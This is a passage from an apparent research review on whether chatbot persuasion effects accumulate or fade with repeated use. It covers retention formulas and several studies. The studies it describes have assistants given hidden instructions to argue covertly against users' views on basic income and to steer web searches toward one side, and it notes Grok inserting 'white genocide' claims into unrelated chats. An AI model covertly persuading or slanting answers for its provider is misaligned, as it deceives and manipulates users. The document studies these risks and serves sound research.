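Yet skill clearly matters over a season. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) gives about 550 at-bats as typical for a season. If Abelson's assumptions hold and at-bats are independent, skill would explain about 64% of the variance in players' averages over that many at-bats, because it has the same effect on each one while good and bad luck increasingly cancel out. Abelson suggested that the small persuasive effects of advertising might also accumulate, and warned that single-shot studies could grossly understate the importance of such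 effects.

Funder and Ozer convert Abelson's result to a correlation of 0.056 and argue that psychologists should stop dismissing effects of this size. They call a correlation of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but "potentially consequential in the not-very long run". Their example is a new student whose agreeable manner slightly improves each social encounter. With 20 encounters a day, she would have 550 encounters, as many as the baseball player's at-bats, in less than a month.

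In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to about a tenth of an SD, or three points on an attitude scale with an SD of 30. A conversation that moves people by ten points has a much larger effect. The argument from small effects therefore matters most for passing remarks, slight biases in what a chatbot recommends, and other influences too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Funder and Ozer calculate that researchers need about 1,500 participants to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero. They also warn that small effects are more likely to be artefacts of the study, so researchers who find them need to be more careful.

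### Why the baseball case does not settle the matter

The total effect of repeated conversations depends on how much of each effect remains when the next one takes place. A baseball player's hit in April still counts in September, but a change in attitude can disappear within a month. If each conversation moved the teacher's rating of the fuel tax by one point and the shift vanished within a week, the effects of monthly conversations would not add up. A formula can include the share of the effect that remains, but its value has to be measured.

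The 550 at-bats also all involve the same skill. The teacher's several hundred conversations may include only three about tax, and the chatbot may not favor the same side in each. Counting all her conversations would greatly overstate how many chances the chatbot has to change any one of her opinions.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable* (2023), generalise the objection. They distinguish the effect researchers observe in a study from the effect in the setting they care about. Repetition can make the second larger than the first, and so can cascades, such as when someone who changes their mind then influences friends. But people can also get used to a stimulus, react against it, or return to their baseline. Anyone who claims that a small effect matters should therefore explain why the processes that amplify it would outweigh those that counteract it. Primbs,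 Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, likewise ask for "evidence and falsifiable reasoning rather than bald assertion".

Anvari and colleagues had reason to worry that psychologists were skipping this step. Of 48 articles that cited one recent defence of small effects, 31 used it to argue that some effect was important, and none considered arguments against the importance of the effect it had observed. But Anvari and colleagues place the same burden on people who call an effect unimportant, so proponents of the minimal-effects reading can't just assume that attitudes return to where they were. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted at least two weeks and grew in effect size. One such study doesn't overturn the general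 expectation that effects fade, but it makes the rate of fading an empirical question.

Consequences can also accumulate when attitudes don't. Funder and Ozer imagine someone whose job leaves them slightly more irritable every evening and who recovers by morning. The irritability never builds up, but over two years the damage to a marriage might. Similarly, if a chatbot briefly makes someone angrier with her sister and she sends a harsh message, the message remains after the anger has gone. Votes, donations and resignations can also outlast the feelings that prompted them. A follow-up survey could find her attitudes back where they started and miss what she did in the meantime.

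### One provider, many users

Small effects can also add up across people. Funder and Ozer imagine a consultant choosing between two television advertisements, one very slightly more persuasive than the other, for an audience of 30 million. The choice matters even though hardly any viewer would notice the difference. This argument doesn't require the effect on any one person to grow over time, so it holds even if individual effects fade fairly quickly, provided that they last until people act.

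The argument is stronger for a chatbot than for most persuaders because so many people use the same one. In an election campaign, rival parties push voters in different directions, and much of the effect cancels. If a million people each moved by one point in a random direction, independently of each other, the average would typically move by about a thousandth of a point. If one provider's model had a consistent slant and moved them all the same way, the average would move by a full point. The slant needn't be deliberate, and no user would see anything unusual in their own conversations.

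Rival providers would weaken this argument if their models leaned in different directions and people used several of them, but much less so if the models shared the same slant. The effect would also shrink if the subject rarely came up, or if journalists and political opponents noticed the slant and publicised it. An audience of hundreds of millions multiplies the average effect per person, so the total is zero if that average is zero.

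The drift that Jiang and colleagues found is a more awkward problem for the argument. A model that shifts toward each user's views doesn't push users in a common direction, so its effects on average opinion could largely cancel, as those of rival parties do. But the same shift could reinforce what each user already thinks. Supporters and opponents of the fuel tax might then grow further apart while the average stayed the same, and a researcher who measured only the average would find no effect.

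## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary chatbot use

A slant in the teacher's chatbot can change her view of the fuel tax only if the tax comes up. Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. People have to receive a message and then accept it. Paid experiments measure only the second step.

### The price of a conversation

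*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examined both steps and is the source of the cost estimate that Simon cites. In its first experiment, some of the 5,198 Prolific participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a man argued for the policy from his experience of teaching undocumented students, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The chat raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the persuasive video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points.

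The second experiment had 5,267 participants, used a newer Claude model and covered three issues: tuition, restroom access for transgender people, and the minimum wage. This time the chats were compared with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which did at least as well.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive than they were in these experiments, where the model typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI systems that beat the champion debaters wrote about that many in a single reply. The estimate of what the first step costs has held up better.

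To find that price, Chen and colleagues tried to buy conversations. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each one cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. In the first experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about five percentage points higher after five weeks, which is one extra supporter for every twenty conversations. So

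cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation ÷ lasting effect = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people a dollar to chat brought the figure down to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific brought it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimated $100 for a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip.

The chatbot's advantage depends on how heavily the advertisement's effect is discounted. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where people are waiting to watch something else. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer for the advertisement and applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. They acknowledge both choices, and add that participants from Meta seemed less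 willing to engage than those from Prolific. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that AI makes persuasion cheaper.

The study by Chen and colleagues is better evidence about reach. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot two or more messages, a rate similar to the response to campaign texts. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes, at best.

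### How often politics comes up

For regular users like the teacher, who open the chatbot themselves, the scarce thing is the subject.

The best figures on political chatbot use come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes academic research and help with government services. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

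If the teacher is typical and has 300 conversations a year, around 17 of them will touch on politics in the broad sense and one or two will be about an election. About once in thirty years, she will ask how to vote. These figures are averages over conversations rather than people, so a programmer who starts fifty conversations a day counts for far more than someone who chats twice a week. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's.

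Estimates also depend heavily on how politics is defined. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the research group Free Systems, used a narrower category and put politics at about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found political content in 3.3%, 3.9% and 18.7% of conversations in three collections of chat logs, and cautions against treating any of these as a rate for all users. In the first collection, politics was more common in long conversations, which leave more room for argument. It appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

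On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters hear few competing messages in these contests, and the election experiments found their largest shifts on a ballot measure. Persuasion that happens on Election Day also has to last only until the person votes.

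Each of these conversations is an opportunity to persuade, though a chatbot that answers even-handedly doesn't use it. The figures measure how much opportunity a biased provider would have. On an ordinary day in September, it would have had very little unless its chatbot raised the subject itself.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

A chatbot that brings up a political subject unprompted risks being noticed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made the news when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a much subtler approach in the summer of 2026. Their field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes closer to the teacher's year than any single-exposure experiment does.

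The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and voice, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled. Those who already used another AI system could import a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete small tasks with the new service, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

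The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. A second group of 632 also kept it but was to have one overtly persuasive conversation in the final survey. The remaining 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The assistant was supposed to raise the policy briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

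Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is somewhat related to jobs, money and automation, which people discuss with chatbots. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat with a chatbot inside the survey, and answered the questions again. The chatbot argued openly against the views of people in the single-conversation group and chatted with everyone else about autumn.

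### A few dozen words at a time

People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and their assistant mentioned basic income in roughly 3.4% of those conversations. Over the eight weeks, 60% of the group saw at least one mention.

The assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without making the assigned argument. The models had more trouble slipping in a case against the policy than a case for it, and their attempts to argue against it often began by describing its benefits. Only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in two months.

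Even this level of exposure required changes during the study. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, identically for all three groups. The share who had seen a mention almost doubled in the last three weeks. The researchers estimated that reaching the same share without these additions would have taken eleven more weeks.

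The mentions were also short. In a typical stealth conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Multiplying 54 words by the average number of mentions gives very roughly 120 words per person over the eight weeks, which is still fewer than in the single overt chat.

### One-tenth of the effect

Assignment to the stealth group moved opinion by 0.034 SD toward the side the assistant argued (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. On a 0 to 100 scale, these would be about 1 and 12 points, so the overt result agrees well with the earlier single-exposure experiments. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation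 shifted it by 21.

The 0.034 figure is statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, but it would be borderline on a two-sided test.

It also averages over all the people whom the arguments never reached. To estimate the effect on those they did reach, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in the share of people with at least one conversation arguing the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, that increase was 51 percentage points:

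effect on people reached = effect of assignment ÷ increase in share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' own figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. The method assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through those conversations. If the hedged mentions also had some effect, 0.068 is an overestimate.

Even the top of that interval is well under half the effect of the overt conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The people the assistant did reach changed their views much less than people who had the overt conversation.

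The models were capable of more. In a separate test on Prolific, overt conversations about basic income with the same two models shifted opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. In an earlier pilot, a similar hidden instruction had an effect of 0.17 SD when the researchers paid people to discuss the relevant subject. The effect in the main experiment may have been limited by how often the assistants raised basic income. They raised it more often with opponents, and stealth persuasion had a larger effect on opponents (0.057 SD) than on supporters (0.022 SD), even though supporters were easier to move in an overt conversation.

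### Did anything build up?

The average effect at the end doesn't show whether each mention added to the previous one, but three other results bear on this.

All participants answered one question about basic income every week. The weekly differences between the stealth group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. This is only weak evidence against the cumulative-influence reading. Two-thirds of the stealth group had seen no mention by the end of the fifth week, so for most of the experiment there was almost nothing to accumulate. Each weekly estimate also had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, larger than the final effect of 0.034 SD, so a slow rise to that level could have gone undetected.

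The second result comes from comparing people who were likely to hear more about basic income with people likely to hear less. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction in place, and counted how often the model would have raised basic income. This is a sensible method because the instruction could not have influenced those earlier conversations. In the stealth group, the third of people with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. The extra conversations did not measurably increase persuasion. For each additional SD in the count, the effect changed by −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

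This counts against steep growth with dose, but not against modest growth. If 1.2 conversations produce 0.034 SD and each one adds the same amount, the additional conversation that the top third received would add about 0.03 SD, and the interval is too wide to exclude an effect of that size. The comparison is between hearing an argument once and hearing it twice, so it doesn't test the effect of hearing it every week for a year.

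The third result supports lasting influence more on some subjects than on others, depending on how often they come up. Velez and colleagues separately analysed people who, shortly before the final survey, had talked about something that offered an opening to bring up basic income.

| Most recent opening before the survey | People | Effect of assignment (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 289 | 0.122 | 0.055 |
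| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Within seven days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| Everyone | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

The pattern is consistent with a passing remark having a noticeable effect that mostly disappears within days. If so, the effects of 1.2 arguments in eight weeks could hardly add up, but a chatbot that had a chance to persuade someone every day might have a larger cumulative effect.

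However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and what participants chose to talk about determined which group they were in. People with an opening in the last day may talk about money more often than others, although the total number of openings had no detectable relation to the effect. The confidence interval for the 24-hour group is about 0.03 to 0.17 SD, so its true effect might be no larger than everyone else's.

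Trust could make each later argument more persuasive, and the experiment also offers a little evidence on this. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the service before the hidden instruction began and 0.021 SD among the others. This difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

### What users noticed

Although the assistant kept its remarks brief and didn't disclose their purpose, some people noticed them. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the service 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. The instruction had a larger measured effect on people's views of the chatbot than on their views of basic income.

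These are differences in what people said. Reported trust in the service and the number of messages sent barely differed between the groups. Because the researchers were paying for ten conversations a week, the message count can't show whether dissatisfied users would have stopped using an ordinary product. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which probably made some of them more watchful than the teacher would be.

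More forceful persuasion would be easier to spot. People rated the overt chat 1.55 SD higher than the placebo chat on trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues also generated new replies to 437 real opening messages, this time under the overt instruction, and scored both sets with a model that predicts which replies people prefer. The overt replies scored 0.41 SD lower. A provider that made its chatbot more forceful would therefore risk annoying its customers, and outside auditors could detect the change by sending the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. But a loss of 0.11 SD in goodwill might not deter a company with a lot to gain from a policy.

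### Rare and weak, or barely tried?

Velez and colleagues come close to the minimal-effects reading. They conclude that openings for persuasion are rare, that a chatbot uses few of them if it doesn't force the subject, and that a sentence or two in the middle of an answer about something else has little effect. Simon describes the same scarcity, and here it appeared among people who were already paying attention to the chatbot. Many features of the experiment should have exaggerated the effect. Participants were unusually interested in politics, but few people had settled views on the issue, the researchers paid for frequent use, and they changed the service halfway through to create more openings. On abortion, the chatbot would have had perhaps a fiftieth as many openings, and people's opinions would have been much firmer.

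Proponents of the cumulative-influence reading can accept every number and still say that the experiment hardly tested their view. Influence can accumulate only through repeated exposure, and more than half of the stealth group never received an argument for the assigned side. The researchers gave the assistant a single issue and a deliberately mild instruction, and they did not train the underlying models to persuade. A provider whose model leaned one way on taxes, wages, housing and crime would have many more chances to influence users, though auditors would also have more answers in which to detect the lean.

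The experiment also did not test influence through feedback or changed habits, because the assistant always opposed the user's view and the main outcome was opinion on basic income.

The experiment is strong evidence against a common fear, that a company could swing opinion on an issue within a couple of months by quietly adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. If Tadepalli is right that AI persuasion has had no detectable effect on elections, an effect of 0.034 SD would help explain why. Velez and colleagues still caution that effects of this size could matter in a close election, although their interval for the imaginary referendum includes zero.

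The study is much less informative about accumulation. People in the stealth group had an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations, each with about 54 relevant words. That is about 65 words in all, a little under a third of what the overt chat contained. By a rough calculation, if persuasion grew in proportion to words, the stealth effect should have been about 0.11 SD, three times the measured effect. Perhaps scattered remarks are weaker, word for word, than a sustained argument, in which case more of them might never add up to much. Or perhaps they worked nearly as well at the time but their effect had mostly faded by the final survey, in which case more frequent remarks could still add up.

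A later survey would have helped to separate these. The registered plan included one four weeks after the first, to measure how long each effect lasted, but the researchers dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, they couldn't measure how much of the overt effect of 0.36 SD lasted. The comparison between the two kinds of persuasion is also not quite even, because they measured the overt effect within minutes and the stealth effect days or weeks after most of the remarks. If the overt effect had shrunk to a little over half, the share Chen and colleagues found remaining after five weeks, it would still have been about 0.2 SD, around six times the stealth effect.

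## Whether repeated effects add up or fade

Suppose the teacher's chatbot argues for the fuel tax every Monday, each conversation raises her rating by one point, and 80% of any shift lasts from one Monday to the next. The first conversation puts her one point up. A week later that point has shrunk to 0.8, and the second conversation takes her to 1.8. The third takes her to 2.44 and the fourth to 2.95. In general,

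effect after n weeks = b + br + br² + … + brⁿ⁻¹ = b(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

where b is the effect that each week's exposure adds, r is weekly retention (the share of the existing effect that lasts to the following week) and n is the number of weeks.

Her rating keeps rising, by less each week, toward a limit of b ÷ (1 − r), which here is five points. At five points, her rating falls by one point over the week and Monday's conversation restores it. So an effect can fade quite fast and still build up to several times the effect of a single exposure.

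The ceiling is very sensitive to r. It is twice b if half of the effect lasts each week, and twenty times b if 95% does. The gap between conversations matters just as much. If the chatbot argued for the tax only three times a year, about 2% of each effect would remain by the next conversation, and her rating would rarely be more than one point above where it started.

Single-exposure experiments measure b. To learn r, researchers have to ask the same people again later.

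### The social-media pilot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla dropped their planned follow-up on basic income, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also describes a pilot with six follow-up surveys. From 21 to 29 July 2026, the researchers randomly gave the assistants of 4,423 users one of two hidden instructions. They told some assistants to argue, as a "thoughtful, well-read friend" would, that social media is good for mental health, and to steer web searches toward supporting evidence. They told the rest to give both sides equal weight. Both instructions applied only when social media came up, and the researchers paid participants to discuss it.

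The table gives the difference between the two groups on a five-question index, next to what a constant weekly retention of 0.82 would produce.

| Weeks after the first survey | Measured effect (SD) | Effect if r = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The three-week result alone implies a weekly retention of 0.84, and the nine-week result alone implies 0.81, so 0.82 is a reasonable middle value. At that rate, half the effect disappears in about three and a half weeks. The later surveys fit the curve loosely, but each is within about one standard error of it.

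That is partly because the standard errors are large, at about 0.04 SD each. The last measurement is compatible with no remaining effect, but also with an effect of 0.11 SD, and the latter would put r at about 0.95. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and between a third and a half of the participants skipped any given survey. The evidence that the effect shrank is much better than the evidence on how fast it shrank. Between the first survey and the last, the effect fell by 0.145 SD, with a standard error of 0.039.

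How much of the effect lasted also varied between questions. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD at first and was still down by 0.10 SD eight weeks later. Agreement that social media does more good than harm rose by only 0.07 SD, and that gain had disappeared by eight weeks. Support for banning under-16s from social media never changed detectably. The change in what people thought scientists believed seems to have outlasted any change in their own views.

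### A worked example

Take b as 0.17 SD and r as 0.82. One conversation like the pilot's every week would then give, after eight weeks,

0.17 × (1 − 0.82⁸) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.75 SD

and eventually about 0.94 SD. On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have an SD of 30, the eight-week figure is about 22 points. This is only an illustration of what simple addition implies, since nobody has observed such a rise.

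The stealth experiment offers a rough check. People whose assistants had the hidden instruction averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, or 0.15 a week, so simple addition predicts an effect of 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 0.11 SD. Velez and colleagues measured 0.034 SD. The true prediction is probably higher than 0.11 SD, because much of the exposure came in the last three weeks and had less time to fade.

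The most natural explanation is that b was smaller, because pilot participants had set out to discuss social media while the stealth group got only passing remarks. If such a remark added 0.05 SD instead of 0.17, the calculation would match the result.

Faster fading would also close the gap, but r would have to be about 0.23, with three-quarters of the effect gone in a week. That looks extreme compared with the pilot. The after-the-fact comparison by recent openings gives faster fading some support. For people with an opening in the last day, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.14 SD on those the arguments reached, close to the pilot's 0.17.

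Or perhaps repetition added nothing. Only 44% of the group had any persuasive conversations, and those people averaged 2.7 each. If only each person's first persuasive conversation had an effect, the calculation would give about 0.04 SD, very close to the measured effect.

Chance may also explain some of the shortfall. If b is at the bottom of its confidence interval, about 0.10 SD, simple addition gives between 0.06 and 0.07, which is just inside the interval around the stealth result.

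The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they imply quite different effects from heavier use. Someone whose assistant argued for the same policy in one remark a week for a year would end up about 0.28 SD from where she started if remarks are weak but fade at the pilot's rate, and about 0.22 SD if they are strong but fade fast. If only the first remark counts, she would end up back where she started.

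### Effects that fade more slowly as they age

Follow-ups at about a month are fairly consistent with the pilot. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect of participants' first conversation with GPT-4o and 42% of the effect of their second remained after a month. Both figures imply a weekly retention of about 0.8.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, report that about a third of the effect on Americans' preference between Harris and Trump remained more than a month later. They based this figure on how well each person's immediate change predicted the same person's change at follow-up, rather than on a comparison of people who had talked to the two kinds of model. They chose this method because it detected lasting effects 85% of the time across the scenarios they simulated, while directly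 comparing the groups detected them only 41% of the time.

But the method loses some of the protection of random assignment, because a person who was already reconsidering might have moved both times without any persuasion. The direct comparison put the remaining share at 26%, and Lin and colleagues could not distinguish that effect from zero. The two methods give very different results for the chance of voting for Trump. The individual changes suggest that 63% of the effect remained, but the difference between the groups fell from 2.2 percentage points after the conversation to 0.04 at follow-up. The direct estimate is too imprecise to rule out "about a third", but that figure is less certain than it looks.

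Sheen (2025) followed people for longer in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. Americans spent about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which argued for letting people buy and sell kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The standardised gap between the groups was 0.42 immediately afterwards, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen weeks.

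Sheen concludes that the change was durable, but the last two gaps were not statistically significant. Sheen bases this conclusion on comparing chatbot users' answers with their own earlier ones, and only 350 of the original 632 participants were left by then. In raw points on the nine-point scale, the chatbot group had moved by just under 0.6 at first and was still 0.32 above its starting point at eighteen weeks, while the control group hardly moved. Between a third and three-fifths of the effect remained, depending on the measure. In a second experiment, which used GPT-4o and added free trade as a topic, the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.13 within a week.

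Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dose in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a model that reasoned either from fixed rules or from consequences, and tested them again two weeks later. Over those two weeks, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 SD in rule-based thinking and from 0.98 to 0.73 SD in consequence-based thinking. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

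The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children after four and a half months. They had not preregistered this follow-up.

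| Time since the conversation | Source | Share of the effect left | Implied weekly retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Sheen, two experiments | 62% and 36% | 0.62 and 0.36 |
| Two weeks | Lyu and colleagues | 59% and 74% | 0.77 and 0.86 |
| One month | Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* | 36–42% | About 0.8 |
| Over a month | Lin and colleagues | 26–34% | About 0.75–0.8 |
| Nine weeks | Velez and colleagues, pilot | 16% | 0.81 |
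| Eighteen weeks | Sheen, first experiment | 31–60% | 0.94–0.97 |
| Ten months (median) | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14% | 0.96 |

Apart from the pilot, studies with longer follow-ups show higher weekly retention. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in topic, model and sample. But the ten-month result alone is hard to reconcile with a constant r of 0.82, which would have reduced 12.9 points to less than a hundredth of a point by then. A better description is that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small remainder fades very slowly.

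That remainder could matter more than anything else in the model. If part of each effect never faded, the total would grow without limit as conversations continued. Suppose 14% of the pilot's effect were permanent. A year of weekly conversations would leave 52 × 0.14 × 0.17 ≈ 1.2 SD, on top of the part that fades. Few people change that much on any political issue in a year, however often they hear about it. So either the remainder also fades, but more slowly, or the effects of repeated conversations don't simply add.

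### Reports of no fading

Some studies have found no fading. In the best known, from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about a fifth and had not risen again two months later. Like the pilot's question about scientists, this study concerned what is true rather than what the government should do. People who learn that a piece of evidence is false may have no reason to start believing it again.

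*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports on conversations meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was virtually the same two weeks later as on the day of the conversation. But the confidence interval for the change includes a loss or gain of about half the original effect. Two weeks is also a short follow-up, since two-thirds of an effect would remain by then at the pilot's rate of decay.

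The claim that chatbots' influence can grow after the conversation is much weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were. A chatbot then pushed them toward a stricter or more lenient view of four of the acts, and 47 participants returned two weeks later. The effect sizes had grown, but the ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

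In the lenient direction, for which the researchers had data from all 47 people, the average immorality rating fell another 0.17 points in the two weeks between the conversation and the follow-up. Ratings of the control acts, which participants had not discussed in moral terms, fell by the same amount, so the shift did not grow relative to the control. In the stricter direction, the average rating rose another 0.23 points, but that result comes from only 26 people. The study is reasonable evidence that a shift in moral judgement can last two weeks, but it provides no real evidence that the shift grows.

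### What breaks simple addition

The formula assumes that the twentieth conversation adds as much as the first and that nobody argues back. The next table relaxes those assumptions one at a time. Every row uses an effect of 0.17 SD for the first conversation and a weekly retention of 0.82. The other numbers are invented to show the shape of the curve.

| Assumption | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 8 | Long run |
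|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects simply add | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Each conversation adds half as much as the last | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0 |
| From the fourth on, each conversation pushes 0.05 SD the other way | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| An equally strong opposing conversation takes place every second week | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.07 | Between −0.09 and 0.09 |

Saturation means that later conversations add less, because the chatbot runs out of new arguments or the person has little further to move. In the second row, the effect peaks in the third week and then falls because the continuing conversations no longer add enough to offset the fading. Gentler saturation would only lower the level at which the effect plateaus.

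Evidence suggests that persuasion saturates within a single conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the ordinary AI made three times as many factual claims as the slowed-down one but had only about 1.4 times the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to a stance and 3.7 among those initially fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to change. Over months, though, new events could keep supplying new arguments.

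Repetition can also backfire. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had students hear the same message one, three or five times. Agreement rose with the first few hearings and then fell. Early repetition lets people take in an argument, but then they tire of it and start looking for objections. The third row of the table follows this pattern. By the eighth week the effect is about zero, so a researcher who measured it only then could conclude that the conversations had never persuaded anyone.

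The students heard identical messages in quick succession. A chatbot can phrase its case differently every time, which might delay the irritation, but rephrasing would not help once the user had noticed a slant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment, found that people who received a strong cue that a model was biased rated it 0.31 SD less persuasive and were 0.20 SD less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Bias that people notice may therefore make them less likely to have another such conversation, and less persuaded if they do.

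Repetition might also make attitudes last longer, and Sheen cites the 1979 experiments as support. This would raise r instead of b, and an increase in r from 0.82 to 0.90 would nearly double the ceiling. Proponents of the cumulative-influence reading can therefore fairly object that the simple formula may underestimate the effect of repeated use. None of the follow-ups above tested whether repetition makes attitudes last longer.

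Frequent opposing messages change the curve more than anything else. When rival arguments arrive every week and are three-quarters as strong as the chatbot's, only a quarter of b is left each week, and the ceiling drops from 0.94 to 0.24 SD. When the two sides take turns, as in the last row, opinion swings around its starting point. A survey would then find a small effect in either direction, depending on which side spoke last.

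The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found much the same in experiments published in 2010. Competing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message held on to it and gave less weight to later ones.

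Sheen argues that talking with a chatbot encourages this kind of careful thought because people have to state their objections and deal with the replies. If so, a chatbot that was the first to explain the fuel tax to the teacher could keep an advantage over her colleagues and the newspapers for months. If she gives the issue only as much thought as most people give a political message, the last argument she hears before voting will probably count for more than the first.

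## What weeks of use and personalisation change

The formula for repeated exposure assumes that the teacher responds to the chatbot in December as she did in January. But a year of use could raise b, the effect of each conversation, by making her trust the chatbot more. It could also change how often she consults it and how often she hears opposing views.

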